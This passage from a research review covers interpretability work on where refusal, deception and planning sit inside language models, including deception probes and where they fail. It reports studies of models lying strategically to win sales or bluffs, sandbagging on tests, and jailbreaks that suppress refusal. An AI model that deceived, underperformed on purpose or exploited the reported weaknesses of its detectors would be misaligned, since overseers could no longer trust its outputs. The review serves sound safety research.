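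In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) extended this argument to truthfulness. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, and selected the 16 whose probes best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than steering 16 random heads. Many researchers would have taken this as sufficient evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads.

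However, the comparison may have been unfair, because Wang and Veitch used the same activation statistics to select the heads and to compute the vectors they added. A head with a poor probe would also get a poor steering vector. So they trained the best possible edit for any chosen set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as tuning the attention layers throughout the model, but so did editing the random heads. When they then edited 24 random heads one at a time, five worked just as well, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

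One plausible reason is that every head writes to the same residual stream, so a trained edit at almost any head can send later layers a signal they already respond to. Controlling the behaviour from a given head would then be easy, and would be almost no evidence that the behaviour is located there. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be involved in what the model represents as true. The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, but the same method can usefully check other claims. If an equally well-chosen edit works at random sites, the success of the original edit doesn't show that its site is special.

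### What the MIB benchmark measures

Researchers often choose their own tasks and measures for evaluating localization methods, which makes the results hard to compare. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed a common benchmark with two tracks. It includes name completion, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions, and covers four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. It also covers a fifth, specially trained model whose circuit is known.

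The first track is for methods that find circuits. The researcher keeps the proposed circuit $C$ running normally, replaces everything else with activations from a different prompt, and calculates

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference. Mueller and colleagues calculate this score for circuits of many sizes, so that a convenient choice of size can't inflate a method's result.

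The best method overall was a refined form of edge attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut. Testing each connection exactly was sometimes worse. On the model with a known circuit, exact testing scored 0.28 at identifying the true connections and the best gradient method scored 0.81, where chance is 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact testing, which is slower, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

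This track would not detect a missing backup. In the example with two redundant heads, the full model scores 5, the empty circuit scores 0 and a circuit containing only head 1 scores 5, so $f = 1$. Only the comparison with a known circuit could show that head 2 was missing.

The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside the model. For addition, a researcher might hypothesize that the model stores whether to carry a 1. The researcher then runs the model on 17 + 25 but swaps in the supposed carry variable from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

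The most successful method was *distributed alignment search*, which learns directions in activation space by training on swaps like these. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the directions learned in Gemma 2 2B produced the predicted answer 79 per cent of the time, averaged over layers. Selected single entries of the activation vectors, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, scored 56 per cent, and sparse autoencoder features scored 48. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than these neurons, despite the effort the field has put into learning them.

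Distributed alignment search optimises for the effect it is scored on, so it may merely find a way to control the model, as the trained edits did with truthfulness. The benchmark partly guards against this, because a swap has to produce different, specific answers for different pairs of prompts. The method can also fail. No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable, and the scores for Gemma were no better than chance. But the benchmark tests controllability, necessity and sufficiency on short questions, and doesn't include refusal or deception, where disagreement about location matters more.

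### Where is refusal?

Refusal is a good case for comparing these methods because researchers have located it in several kinds of place. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues traced it in 2024 to one direction in activation space. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched attention heads, which they said safety research had neglected. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched individual neurons, as did *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026). *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes transplanting blocks of weights and checking whether refusal moved with them.

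| Source | Where they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese* | Directions in activation space | One direction controls refusal |
| Zhou and colleagues | Attention heads in Llama 2 and Vicuna | A few heads, sometimes just one, matter much more than the rest |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Neurons in several models | Intervening on about 5% of neurons restores 90% of safety performance |
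| *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement* | Neurons in a Qwen model | A small set matters much more for safety than random neurons, and little for general ability |
| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Weights in two model families, by layer and type of component | Mainly MLPs, especially in layers 8 to 11 |

Most of these findings are compatible. Heads and neurons could both contribute to a single direction in the residual stream, and the most important neurons could be in layers 8 to 11. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses the refusal direction to identify the heads that matter for safety, which treats the heads and the direction as parts of one mechanism.

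But each answer also depends on which components the study searched. A study that ranks only heads will always put some head first. Zhou and colleagues looked for components that work together, but they assumed that these were all heads, so they couldn't have found a head that depended on an MLP. The studies of neurons have a similar limit. Showing that certain neurons matter more than random ones is good evidence that the behaviour isn't spread evenly across neurons, but it doesn't show whether neurons matter more than heads.

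The head study may conflict with the transplants, since *Localizing Safety Alignment* compares types of component and finds that MLPs predominate. The different kinds of experiment may explain this. Zhou and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same base model share some of their safety heads, and suggest that the base model matters as well as the safety training. If a head does the same job in both the donor and the recipient of a transplant, refusal could depend on that head even though moving its weights across would change nothing. Running both experiments on one model would show whether this is the reason. *Localizing Safety Alignment* warns that its results show where the model stores safety-relevant information, not how it computes refusal.

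The location of refusal may also vary with a model's training and architecture. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* describes a training method that spreads safety over more heads. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports similar refusal representations in transformers and in models that move information between tokens without attention, such as Falcon-Mamba. A rotation could map the refusal direction from one model to another and preserve its causal effect, though the effect was weaker in some models. Attention therefore can't be essential to refusal in general, even if a given transformer relies on particular heads for it.

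Later research also complicates the claim that refusal is one direction. In 2025 work described in *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's ability. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet steering with each of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. A researcher who steered with just one of these directions could easily have concluded that it was the only one.

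Another 2025 result summarised in *Minionese* separates refusing from recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the user's instruction, and a different direction for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Changing the two directions had different effects, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. Researchers looking for a refusal direction had found a part of the model that affects whether it declines, but the model represented the reason for declining elsewhere.

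## Where in the model has deception been found?

Researchers use the word deception for at least three behaviours, and a model may produce them in different ways. In *instructed lying*, a prompt tells the model to give a false answer, so the model has to recall a fact, keep track of an instruction and combine the two. In *strategic deception*, nobody asks for a lie, but the model has a goal that lying would help it reach, such as selling a used car with an oil leak. In *sandbagging*, the model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

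Finding deception would be fairly easy if its different kinds all activated one shared feature. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that such a feature may not exist, and says that lower-level kinds of deception probably depend on separate mechanisms.

Most studies of where deception occurs in a model have used instructed lying, because it is easy to set up. A researcher can change one sentence in the prompt to get a matching honest run for comparison. This is also a streetlight effect, since safety researchers worry most about lies the model wasn't instructed to tell.

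### Probes on the residual stream

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely tested deception probe in 2025. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces it, the probe uses residual stream activations from Llama 3.3 70B after layer 22 of 80. It was trained only on true statements, each following an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so it learned only how the activations differ when the model is instructed to deceive.

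The probe still did well on deceptive role-play and on a scenario about insider trading. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives its AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999 in a summary of earlier work. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

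In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared every layer of six Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes on the last token of each argument. The probes' accuracy was close to chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then fell slightly. The highest accuracy was above 90 per cent, but probes in the smallest models were little better than chance.

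Boxo and colleagues then deleted the direction that a probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. That took about 20 rounds in a Qwen model with three billion parameters and nearly 100 in the one with 14 billion. This doesn't mean the larger model has 100 mechanisms for deception, because arguments for wrong answers differ from arguments for right ones in many ways, including their wording and how well the evidence fits, and a probe could detect each difference separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) concludes from results like these that a general detector may need more varied training data and a more flexible form than a single direction.

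The best layer also depends on the kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lies by open models. The probes read the residual stream of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The table gives the AUROC of a simple linear probe trained on lies from other data sets, and of a probe trained on half of the same data set and tested on the other half.

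| What the model lies about | Other lies, 20% depth | Other lies, 66% depth | Same lies, 20% depth | Same lies, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep this secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a biosecurity or cybersecurity question, when the context is harmful | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
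| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the first two columns, depth matters in opposite directions for different kinds of lies, but the training data matters more. A probe trained on the right kind of lie does far better at either depth, so the information was available at both. The comparison slightly favors these probes, because they read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, and because they could pick up quirks of one data set.

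The strangest result is the AUROC of 0.14 in the last row. The probe did pick up a signal, since reversing its ranking would give 0.86. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. Another possibility is that the probe was tracking something other than deception that was negatively correlated with it in this setting.

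### What the probes were tracking

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found good evidence for that second explanation. They gave three models personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked factual questions. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. That is a broad definition, because a model playing a flat-earther isn't obviously deceiving anyone.

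On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes could distinguish the personas' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, but the two came with different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the same persona prompt, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

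They then tested whether the probes were detecting disobedience rather than lying. One prompt was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]" is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored well below 0.5 on such pairs, so they usually rated the obedient falsehood as more truthful. The exception ranked answers the wrong way round on two of the four other tests.

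To correct these failures, von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe at the same site as one of the earlier probes, the residual stream at the end of the answer, but added examples in which the system prompt told the model to give the false answer. The AUROC on the formatting test rose from 0.105 to 1.000, which is unsurprising because they had designed the new examples to separate truth from obedience. The improvement on the personas, from 0.885 to 0.976 with both answers under the same prompt, is better evidence. These failures therefore don't show that researchers were probing the wrong place, because the earlier training data had trained the probes to detect the wrong distinction.

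The same work shows that the layer where a probe performs best is only loosely related to deception. When von Klinski and colleagues chose layers by performance on data like the training data, Goldowsky-Dill's probe already performed best after layer 4, presumably because the instructions "honest" and "dishonest" are easy to tell apart that early. They moved the probe to layer 22 because it performed best there on deceptive role-play, the same criterion its inventors had used to choose the layer.

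A probe can detect one model's deception from the activations of another model that reads the text. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of Gemini agents using software tools under pressure. It feeds these records to a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probes layer 27 of that model. For falsification, the AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive records at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns. This may be useful for auditing, but it doesn't show where in Gemini the deception was produced, because the probe only had access to GLM's representations of the text.

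Sparse autoencoders have not made it clearer where deception is found. Moustafa and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on Gemma 2 27B after layer 31 of 46, once on the raw residual stream and once on the 131,072 features of a published sparse autoencoder. Averaged over the types of probe, those trained on the features scored 0.67 for lies about the model itself, compared with 0.66 for those trained on the residual stream. The corresponding scores were 0.51 and 0.53 for the user's gender, 0.51 and 0.51 for the harmful questions, and 0.42 and 0.46 for denied knowledge. If the autoencoder had isolated deception in a few clean features, one might have expected the probes trained on them to transfer better.

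The probe that Moustafa and colleagues used doesn't test features whose labels mention deception, because it can use any combination of the 131,072 features and they did not examine which ones it relied on. A label usually comes from the texts that activate a feature most, so a feature labelled "deception" could respond to stories about liars and stay inactive when the model itself lies. To trust the label, a researcher would need to see the feature activate on the model's own lies but not on honest discussions of lying. Changing the feature should also change whether the model lies.

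### Heads that matter when the prompt asks for a lie

Studies that intervene on the model have focused on attention heads. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false, under system prompts that told it either to be honest or to lie. They worked with each head's output and did not search the MLPs.

They first trained probes to predict from each head's activity whether a statement was true, using one prompt, and tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes worked under both prompts. After about layer 23, many gave the wrong answer under the other prompt, with accuracy as low as 10 per cent. The model seems to compute whether the statement is true and then reverse the result. Later layers may also be preparing the output word, "True" or "False", which is the opposite word when the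 model lies. The reversal alone therefore doesn't identify the components that cause it.

Campbell and colleagues copied head outputs from an honest run into a lying run, over the last 25 tokens. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 this way raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 63 per cent. They then left out one head at a time and kept the 46 heads, 0.9 per cent of the model's total, whose absence made the patch less effective. Patching only those 46 worked better than patching all five layers, with 83 per cent correct on scientific facts. Some of the other heads probably counteracted the change.

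The 46 heads came from 50 examples and one pair of prompts, yet they also worked on other topics:

| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 83.0% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 72.1% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 63.5% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 40.2% |

This is strong evidence that the heads can control the lie. The list of heads isn't complete, since leaving out one head at a time can miss any head that has a backup.

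Huan and colleagues searched more widely, examining both MLPs and attention. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and set parts of the model to zero to see whether it would tell the truth instead. They separated the effects by token position.

Much of the activity took place on a few tokens that carry no content. A chat model's input includes fixed markers between the end of the user's question and the start of the reply. On these markers, the logit lens showed the model considering false answers such as Sydney and Melbourne in its later layers, before it had written anything. Huan and colleagues then traced how the lie depended on the markers:

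1. The markers attend to the subject of the question, "Australia", at around layer 10, and to the words that ask for a lie at around layers 11 and 12.
2. MLPs at the markers, roughly in layers 1 to 15, are necessary for the lie. With five consecutive layers of them set to zero, the model often told the truth. The same change had much less effect when the prompt had asked for the truth.
3. The last token before the reply collects information from the markers at around layer 13.

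Huan and colleagues also searched for the fewest heads they could remove to stop the lying. They first picked the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the best head to remove along with it, and so on. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate at which the model makes honest mistakes. The lying also depended on MLPs, which a researcher who searched only heads, as Campbell and colleagues did, would have missed. To that researcher, the result would have suggested that lying depends on only a handful of heads.

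It is less clear that these heads are specific to lying, since they may do a more general job, like the Donkey Kong transistors. For example, a head that carries the word "lie" forward from the prompt might also carry forward an instruction to answer in French.

Huan and colleagues offer some evidence that instructed lying is linked to strategic deception. They derived a direction from pairs of prompts that asked for lies or for truth, and applied it to the residual stream in layers 10 to 15 of a model playing a salesperson. Nobody had told the model to lie, but lying could help it achieve its goal. Steering it towards honesty made it more honest and somewhat worse at selling. So at least one direction affects both instructed and strategic deception, although it might promote truthful statements in general.

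### When does a model commit to deceiving?

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and it may decide to deceive partway through. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers this written reasoning necessary for complicated deception in the models of its time. Locating deception therefore partly means finding the sentence where it occurs, as well as the layer.

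Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for that sentence. They placed four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in five situations where deception pays:

- a card game in which players can bluff about the cards they put down
- guiding someone through a maze while earning a fee for each instruction
- recommending investments on commission
- selling a used car with known defects
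- negotiating a job offer, with the option of inventing a better one

The researchers did not prompt the models to deceive. The researchers could label each outcome automatically because they knew the true cards, map, returns, defects and offers. The maze label is the weakest because it counts any move off a shortest path as deceptive, even if it was an honest mistake.

To estimate when a model commits, Merrill and Srivastava cut its reasoning off after sentence $k$, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it ends up deceiving:

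$$\hat p(k) = \frac{\text{number of deceptive continuations after sentence } k}{50}, \qquad \Delta_k = \hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1)$$

Suppose 12 of 50 continuations are deceptive after sentence 20, and 38 of 50 after sentence 21. The rate rises from 0.24 to 0.76, so $\Delta_{21} = 0.52$. Merrill and Srivastava call any rise above 0.3 a deceptive *commitment juncture*. With 50 samples, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.10, so chance alone would rarely produce a rise above 0.3 between two given sentences.

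Doing this for every sentence would take a lot of compute, so they use a binary search to find an early point at which more than half of the continuations are deceptive, and then sample more points where the rate has jumped most. This reduces the work to about 14 or 15 points per reasoning trace. The resulting data set covers 100,000 traces, half of them honest.

Many deceptive traces had no such juncture. One appeared in 58.2 per cent of deceptive traces from the Qwen model with seven billion parameters, but in only 16.0 per cent of those from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In traces without one, the rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start. Junctures came on average between 57 and 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

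Human readers could often recognise the commitment to deceive by reading the model's reasoning, without examining its activations. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1 per cent of cases when the excerpt ended just before the critical sentence, and in 78.7 per cent when it included that sentence.

### Attention features against activations

Merrill and Srivastava next tested whether a classifier could recognise a juncture from the model's internals. They trained it on four of the situations and tested it on the fifth. Word frequencies barely beat chance at best, with an AUROC of at most 0.544, because models express the decision differently when bluffing at cards than when concealing an oil leak.

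The attention features describe where the last token of a sentence attends, such as how much more it attends to the current sentence than to earlier ones, and how this pattern has changed since the previous sentence. The activation features are the residual stream at the same token after the final layer.

| Model | Attention features | Raw activations, final layer | Attention and compressed activations together |
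|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.673 | 0.645 | 0.708 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.701 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.707 | 0.653 | 0.728 |

Merrill and Srivastava found that attention features did better than last-layer activations in three of the four models. The most useful features tracked where the model attended more than how narrowly it attended. This is only weak evidence in favour of attention, the neglected site, because the advantage averaged less than 0.01 across the four models. The comparison also favours attention, since its features summarise heads from every layer while the activations come only from the last. Boxo and colleagues found that deception probes perform best before the last layer, so a probe on a middle layer might have beaten the attention features, but Merrill and Srivastava's results don't show whether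 it would.

In most of the models, combining features from attention patterns and final-layer activations gave the best score. Attention patterns therefore seem to contain information that is hard to read from those activations.

### The heads behind the deceptive sentence

Merrill and Srivastava start just before a juncture and take both the sentence that committed the model to deceiving and an honest continuation. They run the model on the deceptive sentence, replace the outputs of selected heads with those from the honest continuation, and measure how much less likely the deceptive sentence becomes. To select the heads, they rank them with a gradient-based shortcut on the card game and keep the smallest set that halves the deceptive sentence's likelihood in that game. They then apply the same set to the other situations.

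The following table gives the average reduction outside the card game. The last column is a control, in which the same heads receive activations from unrelated deceptive sentences.

| Model | Heads selected | Selected heads, honest activations | Random heads, honest activations | Selected heads, unrelated deceptive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
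| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

In the three distilled models, these heads clearly matter more than random ones, and for the two Qwen models honest activations have more than twice the effect of unrelated deceptive ones. Heads chosen on a card game also affect car sales and investment advice, which is impressive. GPT-OSS-20B has the largest reduction but the weakest evidence, because unrelated deceptive activations at those 128 heads reduce the sentence's likelihood nearly as much as honest ones do (69.1 per cent against 77.3, each with a standard error of about five percentage points).

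It is also easy to read too much into the measure. The percentages refer to the average probability of each token, so halving it makes one exact 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still deceive in other words. Merrill and Srivastava checked behaviour in one model, R1-Distill Qwen-7B, by steering the selected heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. They think stronger steering could reduce it further, since the model can return to deception once the steering stops.

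The experiment patched only attention heads. Patching MLPs or residual stream directions, if they were chosen as carefully, might have had the same effect or a larger one. The experiment is good evidence that attention takes part in strategic deception, but it doesn't show that attention matters more than other sites.

### Withheld capability

Research on sandbagging has a similar limit. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested four models with prompts to answer exam questions correctly and with prompts to underperform. They recorded only attention-head outputs, at the last token of the prompt. When the models sandbagged, groups of heads whose outputs normally vary together did so less closely. Zeroing the heads with the largest drop at that token recovered more of the hidden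 ability than zeroing random heads from the same layers, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly. Some heads therefore help to suppress the answer, but the search could not have found an MLP that does so.

### How the sites compare

The studies used different models and tasks, so only a rough comparison is possible:

| Study | Behaviour | Sites searched | Not searched | Where the signal or effect was |
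|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Instructed dishonesty in training, strategic deception in tests | Residual stream | Individual heads and MLPs | Layer 22 of 80 |
| Boxo and colleagues | Arguing for wrong answers on request | Residual stream, all layers | Individual heads and MLPs | About two-thirds depth |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Four kinds of lie | Residual stream at two depths, SAE features at one | Other depths, individual heads and MLPs | Depends on the lie |
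| von Klinski and colleagues | Falsehoods in role-play | Residual stream | Individual heads and MLPs | Mostly middle layers |
| Campbell and colleagues | Instructed lying | Head outputs | MLPs | 46 heads in layers 19 to 23 of 80 |
| Huan and colleagues | Instructed lying | MLPs, heads and attention patterns; steering in the residual stream | Individual neurons and features | MLPs in layers 1 to 15 and 12 heads, out of 32 layers |
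| Merrill and Srivastava | Strategic deception | Head outputs, attention patterns and the final layer's activations | MLPs and the residual stream at earlier layers | 0.8 to 8.3% of heads |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Sandbagging | Head outputs at one token | MLPs, the residual stream and other tokens | Heads that lost connections to their group |

As with refusal, researchers who patched attention heads found heads involved in deception, and those who probed the residual stream found a direction associated with it. The two kinds of result are compatible.

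Findings about depth are partly consistent. In the two Llama models where researchers intervened on instructed lying, the decisive attention heads were mostly between a quarter and half of the way through the model. Goldowsky-Dill's probe reads Llama 3.3 70B at 28 per cent of its depth, which is within the range that Campbell and colleagues found in an older Llama of the same size, though this may be a coincidence. The later peak that Boxo and colleagues found does not contradict this, because a signal can stay readable, or become easier to read, long after the model has computed it. Researchers who work on middle layers would at least have a good chance of seeing the signal.

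The streetlight problem also applies to the choice of which positions in the text to study, though this is less familiar. When a model is asked to tell a short lie, much of the computation that produces it happens on marker tokens before the reply begins. In strategic deception by reasoning models, the decisive sentence often comes more than halfway through the reasoning. A researcher who probes only the final answer may miss these positions even when probing the right layer.

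The evidence partly supports the displacement claim. Attention heads contribute to deception, and MLPs contribute to at least one kind of lie, so an account based only on residual-stream directions would leave out part of the mechanism. However, none of these studies found deception that a well-trained probe on the residual stream could not detect. Causal searches have covered both MLPs and heads only for instructed lying. For strategic deception, where the stakes are highest, Merrill and Srivastava intervened only on heads. Researchers could compare the components more fairly by patching the heads, MLPs and residual stream of every layer on that study's pairs of honest and deceptive sentences, and measuring how often the model goes on to deceive.

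## Where in the model has planning been found?

A model that deceives someone over more than a sentence or two usually has to do some planning, because what it writes early has to fit what it writes later. Researchers have mostly studied planning in harmless settings, such as rhyming poems and chess puzzles, where they can tell what the plan ought to be.

Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning that a model does without writing out the plan. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a future word or idea, which causes the model to produce that word or idea at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for that word or idea.

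The second condition is harder to meet. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so that word didn't depend on the plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses an even stricter test, which requires the representation to influence every token that leads up to the planned one. That may be too strict, since a plan can leave much of a sentence unchanged.

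### Information that happens to be useful later

A model's activations can contain information about later words without any planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for this information. Under the *pre-caching* hypothesis, the model computes features at one token that don't help with the next word but will help with later ones. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the next word, and some of this is also useful later.

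They separated the two by changing how models learn. In ordinary training, a mistake at token $j$ also adjusts the computation at every earlier token $i$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at token $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at token $i$. The terms with $j>i$ reward computation at token $i$ that helps the model predict later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* models without those terms and measured how much worse they performed.

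The myopic model did much worse than the ordinary model on an artificial task. Each model received a random number $x$ at each step. In 30 per cent of steps it had to give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and in the rest it had to repeat the current number. Calculating $\sin(10x)$ as each number arrives never helps with the current answer, but the ordinary model learned to do it and reached a loss of 0.003. The myopic model's loss was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero.

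On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, at least in small models. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters). The training texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for a long plan.

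Pre-caching differs from planning, since a model can pre-cache the value of $\sin(10x)$ without planning anything. A plan can also be useful immediately. To choose "an" over "a", a model has to represent that the following word will be "accountant". Even a myopic model can learn to do this because it helps predict the current token, so a small myopia gap does not rule out planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it.

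### The rabbit on the newline

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

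Lindsey and colleagues then tested this by changing features in the model itself:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", trying each token in turn. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline.
- They suppressed "rabbit" alone, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" disappeared because it had depended on the plan. In the graph, the "rabbit" features led to it through features for comparisons.
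- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, whether or not it rhymed.

The second result matters most for the definition because it shows the planned word affecting an earlier one. The 70 per cent figure shows that researchers can impose a plan, but it is weaker evidence that the model usually makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had improvised or their dictionary had missed the features.

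Only attention heads can carry "rabbit" from the newline to the end of the next line, or to the position where the model chooses "like". But the graph doesn't show why the heads attend to the newline from those positions, because the method of Ameisen and colleagues freezes attention patterns.

### Which token carries the rhyme in open models?

Attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the newline than from the first word after it. Ma and Rui then took pairs of prompts with different rhymes, swapped the activations at one token in every layer, and counted how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme:

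| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. In the Qwen and Llama models, the probe had found information that the models barely used, at least from that token. One possible reason is that heads at the newline attend to the rhyming word and copy information from it, but nothing later uses the copy.

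The high figures for the last word are not evidence of planning. Replacing the activations at "fright" with those at "fear" in every layer in effect gives the model a different word. A model that looked back for a rhyme at the last moment would respond in the same way.

Ma and Rui replaced the residual stream in Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time. Replacing it at the last word stopped affecting the rhyme around layer 30 of 62, and replacing it at the newline had the most effect in layer 33, where the rhyme changed in 63 per cent of cases. They traced the transfer from the last word to the newline to five heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing only the part of these heads' output at the newline that came from the last word changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, nearly as often as replacing the whole residual stream there. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, and replacing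 that of the top three together had almost none. The percentages are rough because the experiments used only five pairs of prompts.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a different method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the difference between the average activations on first lines with each rhyme, then added it to the residual stream at a single token. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Model size alone therefore can't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma 2 9B does and a model with 70 billion parameters doesn't.

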